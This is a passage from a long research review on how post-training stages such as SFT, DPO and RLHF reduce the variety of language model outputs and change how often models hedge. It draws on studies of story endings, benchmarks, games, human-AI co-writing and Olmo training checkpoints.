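| Unevenness of thematic steps | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20.0% | 46.6% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral sentences | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Style variance across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

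By the end of training, thematic movement in the model's endings was 22% less uneven than in the human endings. This steadier pace didn't come from smaller steps, since the final model's average step from sentence to sentence was slightly longer than the human one (1.167 against 1.133). When Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each ending, the unevenness score fell by 0.023 for the human endings and by only 0.005 for the final model's, so the changes of pace in the human endings depended much more on sentence order.

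The emotion results are harder to read as a simple loss. The base model wrote melodrama, with conflict in nearly half its sentences. Li and colleagues conclude that post-training overcorrected and left the model farther from human writing than before on every emotional measure. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only narrowly. The base model was 15.5 points below the human level, and the final model was 16.4 points above it. On conflict, the final model was closer to human writing, at about 12 points too low compared with about 27 too high for the base model. The SFT model was the closest of the four to human writing on all three measures, and DPO then moved it away on each.

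Most of the apparent fall in stylistic variety between the base and SFT models could come from the prompt. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the other three models received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue in the same style and voice. Li and colleagues tested the effect of this instruction by putting it in plain text before the base model's openings, using a matched set of *New Yorker* stories. The instruction alone cut the base model's style variance from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70, compared with 0.52 for the SFT model. It did not reduce thematic unevenness, which rose slightly from 0.093 to 0.100.

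The three later checkpoints shared a prompt format, so comparisons among them are cleaner. In the matched set, style variance fell from 0.52 at SFT to 0.34 at DPO. The five continuations that a model wrote for the same opening also became more alike, with style variance at 83% of the base model's after SFT and 37% after DPO. This second result doesn't depend on comparing one model with thousands of authors.

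### Why *The New Yorker* loses most

In the *New Yorker* stories, sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity made up 41.0% of the human endings and 20.7% of the final model's. The drop was much smaller for the workshop stories (26.5% to 19.5%) and for StoryStar (23.2% to 17.3%). The final model wrote with nearly the same emotional intensity whatever it was continuing, so the drop was largest where the human fiction was most intense. Its style hardly varied with the source either. On Li and colleagues' distance measure, human authors in different collections were up to 0.61 apart, compared with at most 0.01 for the final model's continuations.

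This pattern doesn't hold for every measure. Thematic unevenness fell about as much for StoryStar as for *The New Yorker*. Post-training moved the model's style farther from *New Yorker* authors (from a distance of 0.25 to 0.52), but it brought the style closer to the workshop writers (from 0.09 to 0.02) and left it about as close to the StoryStar writers as before. So a person who wants help with an ordinary amateur story may get a better match from the trained model than from the base model, while a literary writer gets a worse one.

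The muted emotion may also be partly specific to Olmo. Li and colleagues compared base and assistant versions of three other models on the *New Yorker* openings. The share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity fell in all three, but stayed well above that of Olmo's final model. It fell from 67.6% to 38.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, close to the human 41.0%, and ended at 35.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and 32.8% for Gemma-3-12B.

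### Riddles, colors and games

People also want more than one answer outside fiction. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) put 1,100 requests to 20 assistants from 2024 and early 2025, including "Tell me a riddle" and "What's the best car to get in 2023?" They drew ten answers to each request and counted how many were different. Two answers counted as different if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new names didn't count. To sort the answers, the researchers trained a classifier on their own judgments, and it matched their judgments on 79% of new pairs.

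GPT-4o averaged 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. In the paper's printed examples, GPT-4o recommends the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times. Eight of the researchers answered the same question, and each named a different car. They all worked or studied at one university, so this probably underestimates how much people in general would differ.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, was the most varied, with 6.74 different answers. But it scored 2.81 out of 10 on the benchmark's combined measure of novelty and quality, below GPT-4o's 3.27, so a good part of its variety was of little use. Gemma 2's 2-billion-parameter version gave 5.66 different answers, compared with 3.03 for the 27-billion-parameter version, and it also had the better combined score. Zhang and colleagues tested only finished assistants, not base models, so their results don't show how much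 of the sameness came from preference optimization.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, came closer to isolating the effect of preference training. They wanted to know whether a model can stand in for a population of people who think differently from one another. They compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. In most pairs, both models had learned from example answers, but only one also had preference training, usually on preferences from an AI judge.

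In one test, they used each model to simulate 150 people and asked each simulated person twice which color goes with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". In a real population, a person's two answers tend to be closer to each other than to a stranger's answers. If all the simulated people are really the same person giving noisy answers, the two gaps will be about equal. The score measures how far apart the gaps are. Human participants scored 15.82, and no model came near that. Preference training lowered the score by about 0.5 on average. The effect was statistically clear but small next to the distance between the models and people, most of which was there without preference training. (Two of the ten models dropped out of this test because they gave too many invalid answers.)

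In the other test, people and models judged which of two things is more like a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From the answers, Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a group contains more than one version of a concept. Among people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference training lowered it by 0.08 on average, and a few models without preference training reached the human level. Unlike people, the models didn't disagree more about politicians than about animals.

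The case for variety is less arguable in games, because a predictable player loses. West and Potts had versions of Llama 3.1 play rock-paper-scissors and a game with seven hiding places. The opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and always played against its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the 70-billion-parameter versions. Tulu 3 is an openly published post-training recipe that uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

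| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hiding game |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu 3 after all stages | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Both SFT and DPO made the model easier to beat. DPO's effect was about twice as large as SFT's in rock-paper-scissors, while SFT's was somewhat larger in the hiding game. The post-trained versions were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, a pattern the base model did not show.

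The same researchers asked for ten random numbers in a row instead of one. The post-trained models now used the numbers more evenly, so they looked varied on a simple count, but they were still easy to predict because they avoided repeats. Ten truly random draws from 0 to 10 contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries, yet a list without repeats was the most common result for every post-trained version. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a truly random process does.

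### Do different models give the same answers?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that asking several companies' assistants the same question gives much less variety than they had hoped for. They took 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations and drew 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where identical texts score 1. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

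Jiang and colleagues contrast a similarity of 0.8 with the 0.1 to 0.2 that answers to unrelated questions score. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question will be far more alike than that, because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same question with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them were above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' runs, 61% of all same-question pairs were above 0.8, two to three times the share in this stricter baseline. The models do converge, but much less dramatically than the original comparison suggests. The current text of *Artificial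 Hivemind* accepts that unrelated answers are only a rough reference point.

The two teams also disagree about the original paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models and saw two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model read the answers and record what each compared time to. Of the answers Jiang's team shared from 43 models, 90.2% compared time to a river and only 3.3% to weaving. Of the answers from 15 newer models by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, 80.5% used a river. The correction makes the models look more alike on this question, because one idea dominates instead of two, followed by a long list of rare ones.

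But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labeling model could classify. We also don't know how many people would choose a river, which is among the oldest metaphors for time. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

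Their study offers some evidence that part of the sameness comes from short prompts. When the prompt asked for startling imagery without clichés, or told the model to avoid what most language models would write, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and many more answers were impossible to classify.

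Neither team compared assistants with base models. Jiang and colleagues say the similarity between models could come from shared pretraining text, from alignment, or from training on one another's output. Only the second explanation would make it a drawback of preference optimization.

### People who write with models

Writers who use an assistant might edit out the sameness or pass it on to their readers. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that readers rated stories written with AI help as more creative, but that these stories were more alike than stories people wrote alone. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) found similar clustering among ideas people came up with using ChatGPT. Moon, Green and Kushlev (2024) found that each human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection of essays as each GPT-4 essay did.

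An earlier experiment bears more directly on training. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that Padmakumar and He (2023) compared argumentative essays people wrote with a base model, with InstructGPT, or without a model, and found that writing with InstructGPT reduced variety in both wording and content. The base model condition helps separate the effect of post-training from the effect of accepting suggestions from any model. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of preference optimization, because InstructGPT had been through SFT as well as RLHF.

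In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied where in the process a person makes the most difference. They passed stories along a chain of contributors, who planned, drafted, reviewed and revised them in turn. The study had 333 human participants and produced 427 stories. Stories made entirely by AI agents were rated more creative than stories by people alone, but were less varied.

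The researchers then gave people one role in an otherwise automated chain. When people did the planning, the stories became more varied without losing creativity ratings, and the added variety lasted through the AI writing and revising that followed. When people did the revising, variety also increased, but the ratings fell. Having people draft or review helped much less. The AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on what they received, whereas people more often cut things or changed them substantially. These results suggest that much of the sameness starts with the first idea. However, the study measured variety in meaning, so the human-planned stories may still have sounded alike. Each arrangement also had fewer than 30 chains, which is a small sample on which to base advice about organizing creative work.

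Writers could also use more than one assistant. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that a single general assistant may pull many writers toward the same ideas, while several assistants with different roles may widen the range. Because different companies' models are similar, a second assistant may not help much unless it has a different role.

### Do readers notice, and do they mind?

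Most of these numbers come from software, which may measure variety that a reader wouldn't notice. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the endings in *Narrative Flattening* felt flat, and they make no claim about quality. Their emotion classifier sorted sentences into four categories (conflict, surprise or curiosity, neutral, and everything else) and was right for about 66% of test sentences. Word counts capture repetition that readers can easily see, such as the recurring lighthouse, but they don't show whether the lighthouse stories share a plot.

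West and Potts paid crowdworkers to compare pairs of four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, generated with the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. In separate comparisons, the workers chose which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. The base model wrote the poem rated most original on each of the four topics. The test was small, with five poems per model on each topic, but readers did notice the kind of difference that the automatic measures suggest.

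The readers didn't prefer the more original poems, though. The base model never won on pleasantness, won on preference for only one topic, and had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Across the poems, preference rose with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and was almost unrelated to originality (−0.08). A model trained on these readers' choices would have learned to write pleasantly. The higher ratings for AI-written and AI-assisted stories are consistent with this. In that sense, training that reduces originality is still working as intended, because it gives people what they chose.

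However, readers chose one text at a time, and someone who reads a single story about Elias and his lighthouse has no reason to mark it down. An editor who receives 200 of them could reasonably complain about the repetition, but pairwise comparisons don't capture that complaint. This is probably the best reason not to let readers' preferences settle whether the lost variety was worth having.

People's preferences also vary more than a single reward score can express. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of answers to open-ended questions, and the judges often split almost evenly. Reward models' scores correlated less with average human ratings when people rated the answers about equally. Some of that drop is statistical, because any correlation weakens when one quantity barely varies. Still, if a reward model scores equally good answers differently, training will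 amplify those differences and can narrow the range of answers the trained model gives, even where readers have no favorite.

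## Which stage of training removes the variety, and how much of it was error?

### The model that wasn't trained with RLHF

Early arguments about mode collapse in language models relied on a single OpenAI model, text-davinci-002. The 2022 post *Mysteries of mode collapse*, by the pseudonymous researcher janus, compared it with davinci, an older base model. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost identically each time that there is no one answer, often giving its next token a probability above 99%. When janus rewrote a sentence in the middle of a reply, the continuation usually returned to nearly the same ending. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favored 97, whereas davinci spread its probability fairly evenly. Raising the temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely to be sampled, hardly changed the replies at 1.4, and at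 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense.

The post's title originally ended with "due to RLHF". Then janus learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and put a correction at the top. OpenAI had used SFT, on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. For months, in discussions with dozens of people, janus had attributed the model's odd behavior to RLHF, and nobody had objected.

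Even with the correction, raters' preferences may still be part of the cause. Keeping only top-rated outputs also trains the model on what raters like, although it needs no reward model. The outputs also came from earlier models, and if any of those had been through RLHF, SFT could have copied a habit that RLHF created. Still, the case shows that a stage that works purely by imitation can produce near-identical answers.

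Researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, later tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. Their reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that this model did not fixate on 97. Across four random-number prompts, the base model's predictions were not consistently more spread out than those of the trained models. They also retried a prompt for a story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot. The model text-davinci-002 had kept ending this story with the narrator leaving. The older base model, davinci, ended it with somebody leaving in six of ten attempts, though at a low temperature, which makes any model more repetitive. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty keeps an RLHF model near its starting point, while ordinary SFT usually has no such restraint.

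One reader objected that entropy was the wrong thing for Conjecture to measure. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, but such a model could still end every story with a wedding party. The reader had found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than text-davinci-002's. That evidence is anecdotal, but the objection is a good one, and later studies have mostly compared whole answers.

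### SFT against RLHF

Kirk and colleagues made the first careful comparison of the two stages. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first by SFT on about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries, then by RLHF with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons. Summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after SFT, though their logical variety hardly differed. Summaries of different posts also varied slightly less after RLHF.

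The SFT model also wrote 16 summaries of each post, and the reward model picked the best. The winning summaries varied in wording and meaning across posts about as much as ordinary SFT summaries, or more. The reward model's preferences therefore can't fully explain why RLHF summaries of different posts resemble each other. However, picking the best of 16 is fairly mild selection, and stronger selection for the same preferences might have had a larger effect.

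When Kirk and colleagues raised β, the weight on the KL penalty, the summaries got worse, as expected, but summaries of the same post also became less varied. The formula for the ideal model predicts the opposite, since a larger β should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT version. Training evidently doesn't always follow the formula, so raising β is a less dependable way to preserve variety than the theory suggests.

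In a second task, following general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspect that their measures suit short outputs better than long ones. Another possible reason is the training data. The SFT model in this task had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model. If RLHF had narrowed those answers, both models in the comparison would have inherited the effect.

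Kirk and colleagues didn't report how varied the base model's outputs were, so their study can't show how much of that variety SFT removed. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper by O'Mahony and colleagues, followed a series of models through each training step and found that SFT and reward-based training affect token-level and whole-output variety differently. Karouzos and colleagues cite it as attributing the loss of variety in creative tasks to the reward step.

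### Thirteen checkpoints of one model

Karouzos and colleagues compared the stages in the most detail, using 13 published checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. One is the base model. Three come from the reasoning line, Think, and three from the chat line, Instruct, with each line sampled after SFT, DPO and RLVR. The other six, called RL-Zero, were trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. They removed the reasoning text before scoring, so the results cover only final answers.

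The table shows the average change in semantic variety at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −62 | −38 | none |
| DPO | −4 | −23 | none |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 | 93 |

The two main lines end with nearly the same amount of variety, but the reasoning line's loss happens almost entirely at SFT, while a substantial part of the chat line's loss happens at DPO. The chat line's SFT figure needs careful reading because its SFT started from the reasoning line's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. At that checkpoint, variety had already fallen to 38% of the base level, and the second round of SFT raised it to 62%, so SFT can restore variety as well as remove it.

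The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the chat line's figures for seven of them.

| Task | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing stories | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 |
| Questions about values | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 |
| Real chatbot requests | −61 | −2 | −1 | 35 |
| Summarizing news (CNN/DailyMail) | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions | −8 | −48 | −12 | 33 |
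| Predicting a program's output | −9 | −63 | −3 | 26 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45 |

SFT removed far more semantic variety than DPO did for stories, values and everyday requests, where people complain most about sameness. DPO had its largest effects on tasks that leave less room for personality. For style, however, *Narrative Flattening* found that DPO removed more variety than SFT did, making continuations of the same opening much more alike.

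The gains that came with DPO's loss of variety also differed by task. On news summaries, the share that a GPT-4.1-mini judge preferred to the reference summary rose from 20% to 95%. There was no measured gain on the misconception questions, where accuracy fell from 9.4% to 8.2% and the share of questions with at least one correct answer out of 16 fell from 24% to 21%.

RL-Zero's 93% is a weak argument for skipping SFT and DPO, because these models had changed little in other ways. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished reasoning model. The same judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's, so training had had little opportunity to narrow them. Three of the six models also lost roughly half their variety on a set of general instructions. Because RL-Zero mostly used checkable rewards, its results are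 weak evidence about training on preferences.

### Two teachers

Karouzos and colleagues think the reasoning line lost so much variety so early because of its SFT data. Two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated all 2.3 million examples. SFT trains a model to imitate its examples, so even that many can leave it with a narrow range of answers if the two models' outputs are similar. The chat line's SFT data, about 2.2 million examples, came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which may be why SFT restored some variety in that line.

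The Olmo comparison can't confirm this, because the two lines also differed in starting point, subject matter and whether the examples contained reasoning. Other work gives the explanation some support. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from several source models preserved more of the variety in a model's output than fine-tuning on text from less diverse sources. In a more controlled test, *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) gave Qwen3 models either diverse or similar worked solutions for SFT, then the same reinforcement learning. After 75 steps, the models that had learned from diverse solutions still used more varied wording in their correct answers. The test compared pairs of adjacent words, so it doesn't show that the models had kept more ways of solving a problem.

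Longer SFT can also reduce variety with almost no improvement in accuracy. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares checkpoints from a shorter and a longer run. With longer training, token entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024, while first-try accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%. The extra gain from allowing several tries shrank from 15.3 to 11.2 points.

Karouzos and colleagues also use the early loss to explain why DPO removed so little variety from the reasoning line, which by then had little left. That can't fully explain the difference, because DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained. It took only 4 of the reasoning line's remaining 38 points, about a tenth, but 23 of the chat line's 62, more than a third. They add that, to a narrowed model, the preferred and rejected answers are about equally typical, which would weaken DPO's updates. But the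 preference data also differed. GPT-4.1 had judged nearly half of the chat line's pairs, whereas the reasoning line's pairs simply set a strong model's answer against a weak one's. Actual judgments of quality may narrow a model more than such pairs do. Karouzos and colleagues consider the data difference less important than the state of the model after SFT, but their study can't separate the two.

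They also blame the direction of DPO's KL penalty, but as GX-Chen and colleagues showed, reversing the penalty is not enough to prevent collapse.

Reasoning before answering might also make answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the reasoning models answer directly. They report that this restored no variety on any task, and their scores support that for most tasks. On the three summarization tasks, however, the final model's semantic variety roughly doubled. Its summaries also got much worse (on CNN/DailyMail, the judge preferred 50% of them to the reference, down from 98%), so the added variety probably came largely from bad summaries.

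### More words, fewer ideas

In story writing, the reasoning model's score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 between the base and final checkpoints, while its score for variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that trained models use varied vocabulary to express the same content.

Part of the rise may come from models repeating themselves less after training. The wording score counts distinct runs of words in all 16 answers together, so it drops when a single answer repeats itself. Training that stops the repetition will raise the score even if the model has no more ways of phrasing an idea than before. Base models often get stuck in loops, especially at low temperatures. In Conjecture's ten attempts at the lawyer story, davinci fell into endless repetition three times. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, below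 the 1.0 recommended for the base model. At its recommended settings, the base model's wording score for stories was 0.36 instead of 0.23.

The semantic score compares whole answers with each other, so loops affect it less directly. Its fall reflects the kind of sameness that the reader of Conjecture's post described, which a study that measures only tokens or word choice will miss.

### Removed errors and narrowed answers

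Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate these from the rest, Karouzos and colleagues measure variety among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. In an invented example, a base model writes six functions to add the numbers from 1 to n. Two use a loop, one uses a formula, one calls itself, and two are wrong in different ways. If similarity is 1 for two answers that use the same method and 0 otherwise, variety is the share of pairs that differ. Among all six answers, 14 of the 15 pairs differ, so the variety is 0.93. Among the four correct answers, five of the six pairs differ, so it is 0.83.

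After training, all six functions work, but five use a loop and one uses the formula. Ten of the 15 pairs now match, so variety is 0.33 both overall and among correct answers. It fell by 0.60 overall and by 0.50 among correct answers, so about 83% of the loss remains when we ignore wrong answers. If the trained model had used each of the three methods twice, variety would have been 0.80. The overall loss would then have been only 0.13, and about a quarter of it would have remained among correct answers.

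The next table applies the same calculation to the chat line's published scores. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. MBPP and HumanEval contain short programming problems.

| Task | Base, all answers | Base, correct only | Final, all answers | Final, correct only | Loss that persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
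| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

In their text, Karouzos and colleagues give different figures for two of these tasks, 83.4% for IFEval and 38% for MBPP, but their scores don't yield those figures for either line. The 38% may be the share of the loss that came from removing errors, since 100% minus 62% is 38%. On either set of figures, most of the narrowing on IFEval affected acceptable answers, and nearly all of the narrowing on HumanEval removed bad code.

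The method is weak when the base model is poor at a task, because the score for correct answers uses only questions with at least two correct answers. On HumanEval, the base model's functions were right 18% of the time, compared with 81% for the final chat model. The base model's score must therefore come from a smaller and probably easier set of problems, which may allow fewer or more solutions than the rest.

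Total variety can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding a loss of variety among correct answers. After a longer run of training on code, one RL-Zero model got about 67% of its HumanEval functions right. Its total variety was slightly higher than the base model's (0.439 against 0.411), but the variety among its correct answers was lower (0.071 against 0.123).

Karouzos and colleagues link variety among correct solutions to the benefit of voting, which means asking a model several times and taking the most common answer. On GSM8K, voting over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the reasoning model's by only 0.4 points. Much of this difference arises because the reasoning model was already right 93% of the time. Two models that both scored about 49% on algebra problems allow a fairer comparison. The one with twice the variety among correct solutions gained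 15 points from voting, and the other gained 7. However, the benefit of voting depends directly on how much the wrong answers differ from each other, and a model with varied correct solutions may simply also make more varied mistakes.

### Counting only the good answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that users care about how many different usable answers they can get. They compared base, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They gave the models 108 open-ended programming prompts and counted a program as valid if it ran on every test input without an error or an empty result. They counted two valid programs as the same if their outputs matched on every test, so no language model had to judge the results.

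Preference-tuned models produced a greater total variety of valid programs than base or SFT models did because many more of their programs were valid, even though those valid programs were more similar to one another. For example, if each model writes 100 programs, the base model might produce 20 that run, all different, while the trained model produces 80 that run, of which 50 are distinct. Training has therefore increased the useful variety for someone who can generate a large batch and discard the failures.

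Shypula and colleagues report the same overall advantage for preference-tuned models on 100 story prompts, but their story score also rewards quality. For each pair of stories, it multiplies the two quality ratings by one minus the stories' similarity, with GPT-4.1-mini supplying all the ratings. If training raises the typical quality rating from 0.5 to 0.8, the product of the two ratings grows from 0.25 to 0.64, so the difference between the stories could shrink by about 60% without lowering the score. The result shows that training improves a combination of quality and variety, but a reader who mainly wants unusual stories might weigh the two differently.

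Karouzos and colleagues measured quality and variety separately for stories. The final reasoning and chat models each beat the base model in more than 97% of comparisons, again with GPT-4.1-mini as judge. The semantic variety of their stories was 63% lower, and the effective number of different stories in 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Most of the gain in quality and most of the loss of variety came at SFT. In the chat line, the SFT model already won 93% of comparisons. DPO raised this to 97% and removed another 9% of the base model's variety. A win rate near 100% can't rise much, so DPO may have improved the stories more than these figures show.

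### The chat format

An assistant normally receives a request inside a chat template, a fixed layout of markers that separates the user's message from the reply. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the collapse in variety to the template itself. Janus had noticed something similar with text-davinci-002, whose random numbers were spread fairly evenly when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter but much less evenly when the same code appeared in a chat.

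The chat template complicates comparisons with a base model, which usually gets plain text. Some of the lost variety that researchers attribute to SFT may come from the template introduced with it. That effect would still come from training, because the template's markers have no special meaning before post-training. But it would mean that a trained model can produce more variety than its normal chat behavior suggests. Comparisons between SFT and DPO checkpoints have less of this problem if both use the same template.

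### How much of the loss is due to preferences?

In Olmo's chat line, DPO accounts for 23 of the 66 points of semantic variety lost by the end of training, about a third. In the reasoning line, it accounts for roughly a sixteenth. For stories, DPO's share is about a seventh in the chat line and a tenth in the reasoning line. On this evidence, preference optimization contributes to the loss, but SFT on other models' answers causes more of it.

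The Olmo figures may understate the effect of preferences, because finished assistants wrote the SFT examples. If preference training had made those assistants more uniform, Olmo would have learned some of that uniformity from their answers, and the stage-by-stage comparison would attribute it to SFT. Olmo's DPO data also contained few judgments by people. The summarization experiment by Kirk and colleagues avoids both problems, since people wrote the examples and made the comparisons. In that experiment, RLHF clearly reduced the variety among responses to the same prompt. This is the best evidence that preference optimization itself reduces variety, though it covers one task and models that are now old. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also reports that the entropy of a model's responses fell continuously during RLHF.

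Other model families don't all follow Olmo's pattern. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) also attributes much of the loss of variety to SFT. As SFT improved first-try accuracy on reasoning tasks, the chance of finding a right answer in several tries fell, and reinforcement learning didn't restore it. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports the opposite for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics. SFT on solutions from outside the model increased the number of plausible continuations at each step and the chance of solving a problem in several tries, while reinforcement learning made the model more predictable. Perhaps the specialized base model started with a narrow range that the new examples widened.

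The 13 Olmo checkpoints share one base model, one size and one order of stages, so we can't use them to determine what DPO would remove if it came first, or whether a larger model would keep more. That would require training several base models on the same human-written examples and the same human comparisons, and also applying each stage alone. Until that is done, a figure such as "a third" should be read as describing Olmo's chat line, not preference optimization in general.

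## Do trained models stop saying that they are unsure?

A hedge helps a reader only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 gardening questions and gets 60 right. It writes "I'm not sure" on 24 of its 40 wrong answers and on 6 of its 60 right ones. This is an informative hedge, because an answer with the phrase is wrong 80% of the time and an answer without it only 23% of the time. Now suppose an equally accurate model ends all 100 answers with a stock caveat, "conditions vary, so consult a local expert". Readers can't tell from the caveat which 40 answers to distrust.

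Training can remove informative hedges while adding stock caveats, so the number of cautious phrases might barely change. Complaints that assistants are too sure of themselves and that they give too many warnings can therefore both be right.

### Nine models from 2023

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, counted epistemic markers in the answers of nine models in public use in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to each model under 49 instructions, for a total of 125,244 queries.

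When the models received only the question, about 5% of their answers contained a phrase expressing certainty (a strengthener) or uncertainty (a hedge). The share rose to 16% with an instruction to reason step by step and to 65% with an instruction to state how certain they were. Across all the instructions, 20% of answers contained strengtheners and 14% contained hedges. Answers with a strengthener were wrong 47% of the time.

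Hedged answers were wrong 68% of the time, so even these models' hedges were somewhat informative. But the models rarely volunteered them, though the 5% figure may be low because a reply to a multiple-choice question can be a single letter. Answers that included "I'm certain" were wrong 47% of the time, but that figure comes mostly from instructions that asked for reasoning or certainty, so it doesn't describe ordinary use. Leaving out hedges still matters, because people in a trivia game that Zhou and colleagues ran relied on unmarked answers about as often as on answers marked as certain.

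### Where did the confident tone come from?

To find the cause, Zhou and colleagues compared models from different stages of training. OpenAI's davinci (a base model) and text-davinci-002 (after SFT) both wrote more hedges than strengtheners, while text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, wrote more strengtheners than hedges. The same reversal appeared between the base and chat versions of Llama 2, but the chat version had been through both SFT and RLHF, so that comparison can't separate their effects. The OpenAI series is more direct evidence that RLHF is the cause, although text-davinci-002 had already been trained on outputs that labelers rated highly.

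These counts don't show whether the base models hedged in the right places, and *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they did. GPT-2 and a set of small Japanese models, none of them trained with RLHF, answered questions on topics inside and outside their training data, 30 times each. None hedged significantly more on the unfamiliar topics. The paper attributes this to language models picking up the hedging habits of their training text, regardless of what they know. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards and answered only 30 questions, so the result may not apply to large base models. Still, we can't assume that RLHF destroyed an informative signal, because some of what it removed may have been only a tentative style.

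Zhou and colleagues also looked at four public preference datasets. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They also chose plain texts over those with strengtheners, so the bias against expressed doubt was not a preference for expressed certainty.

The bias is small, but training can amplify it. If the 9% means that plain text won about 54.5% of such comparisons, the reward gap is nearly as large as the one that made hedged answers about tomatoes rare in the earlier example.

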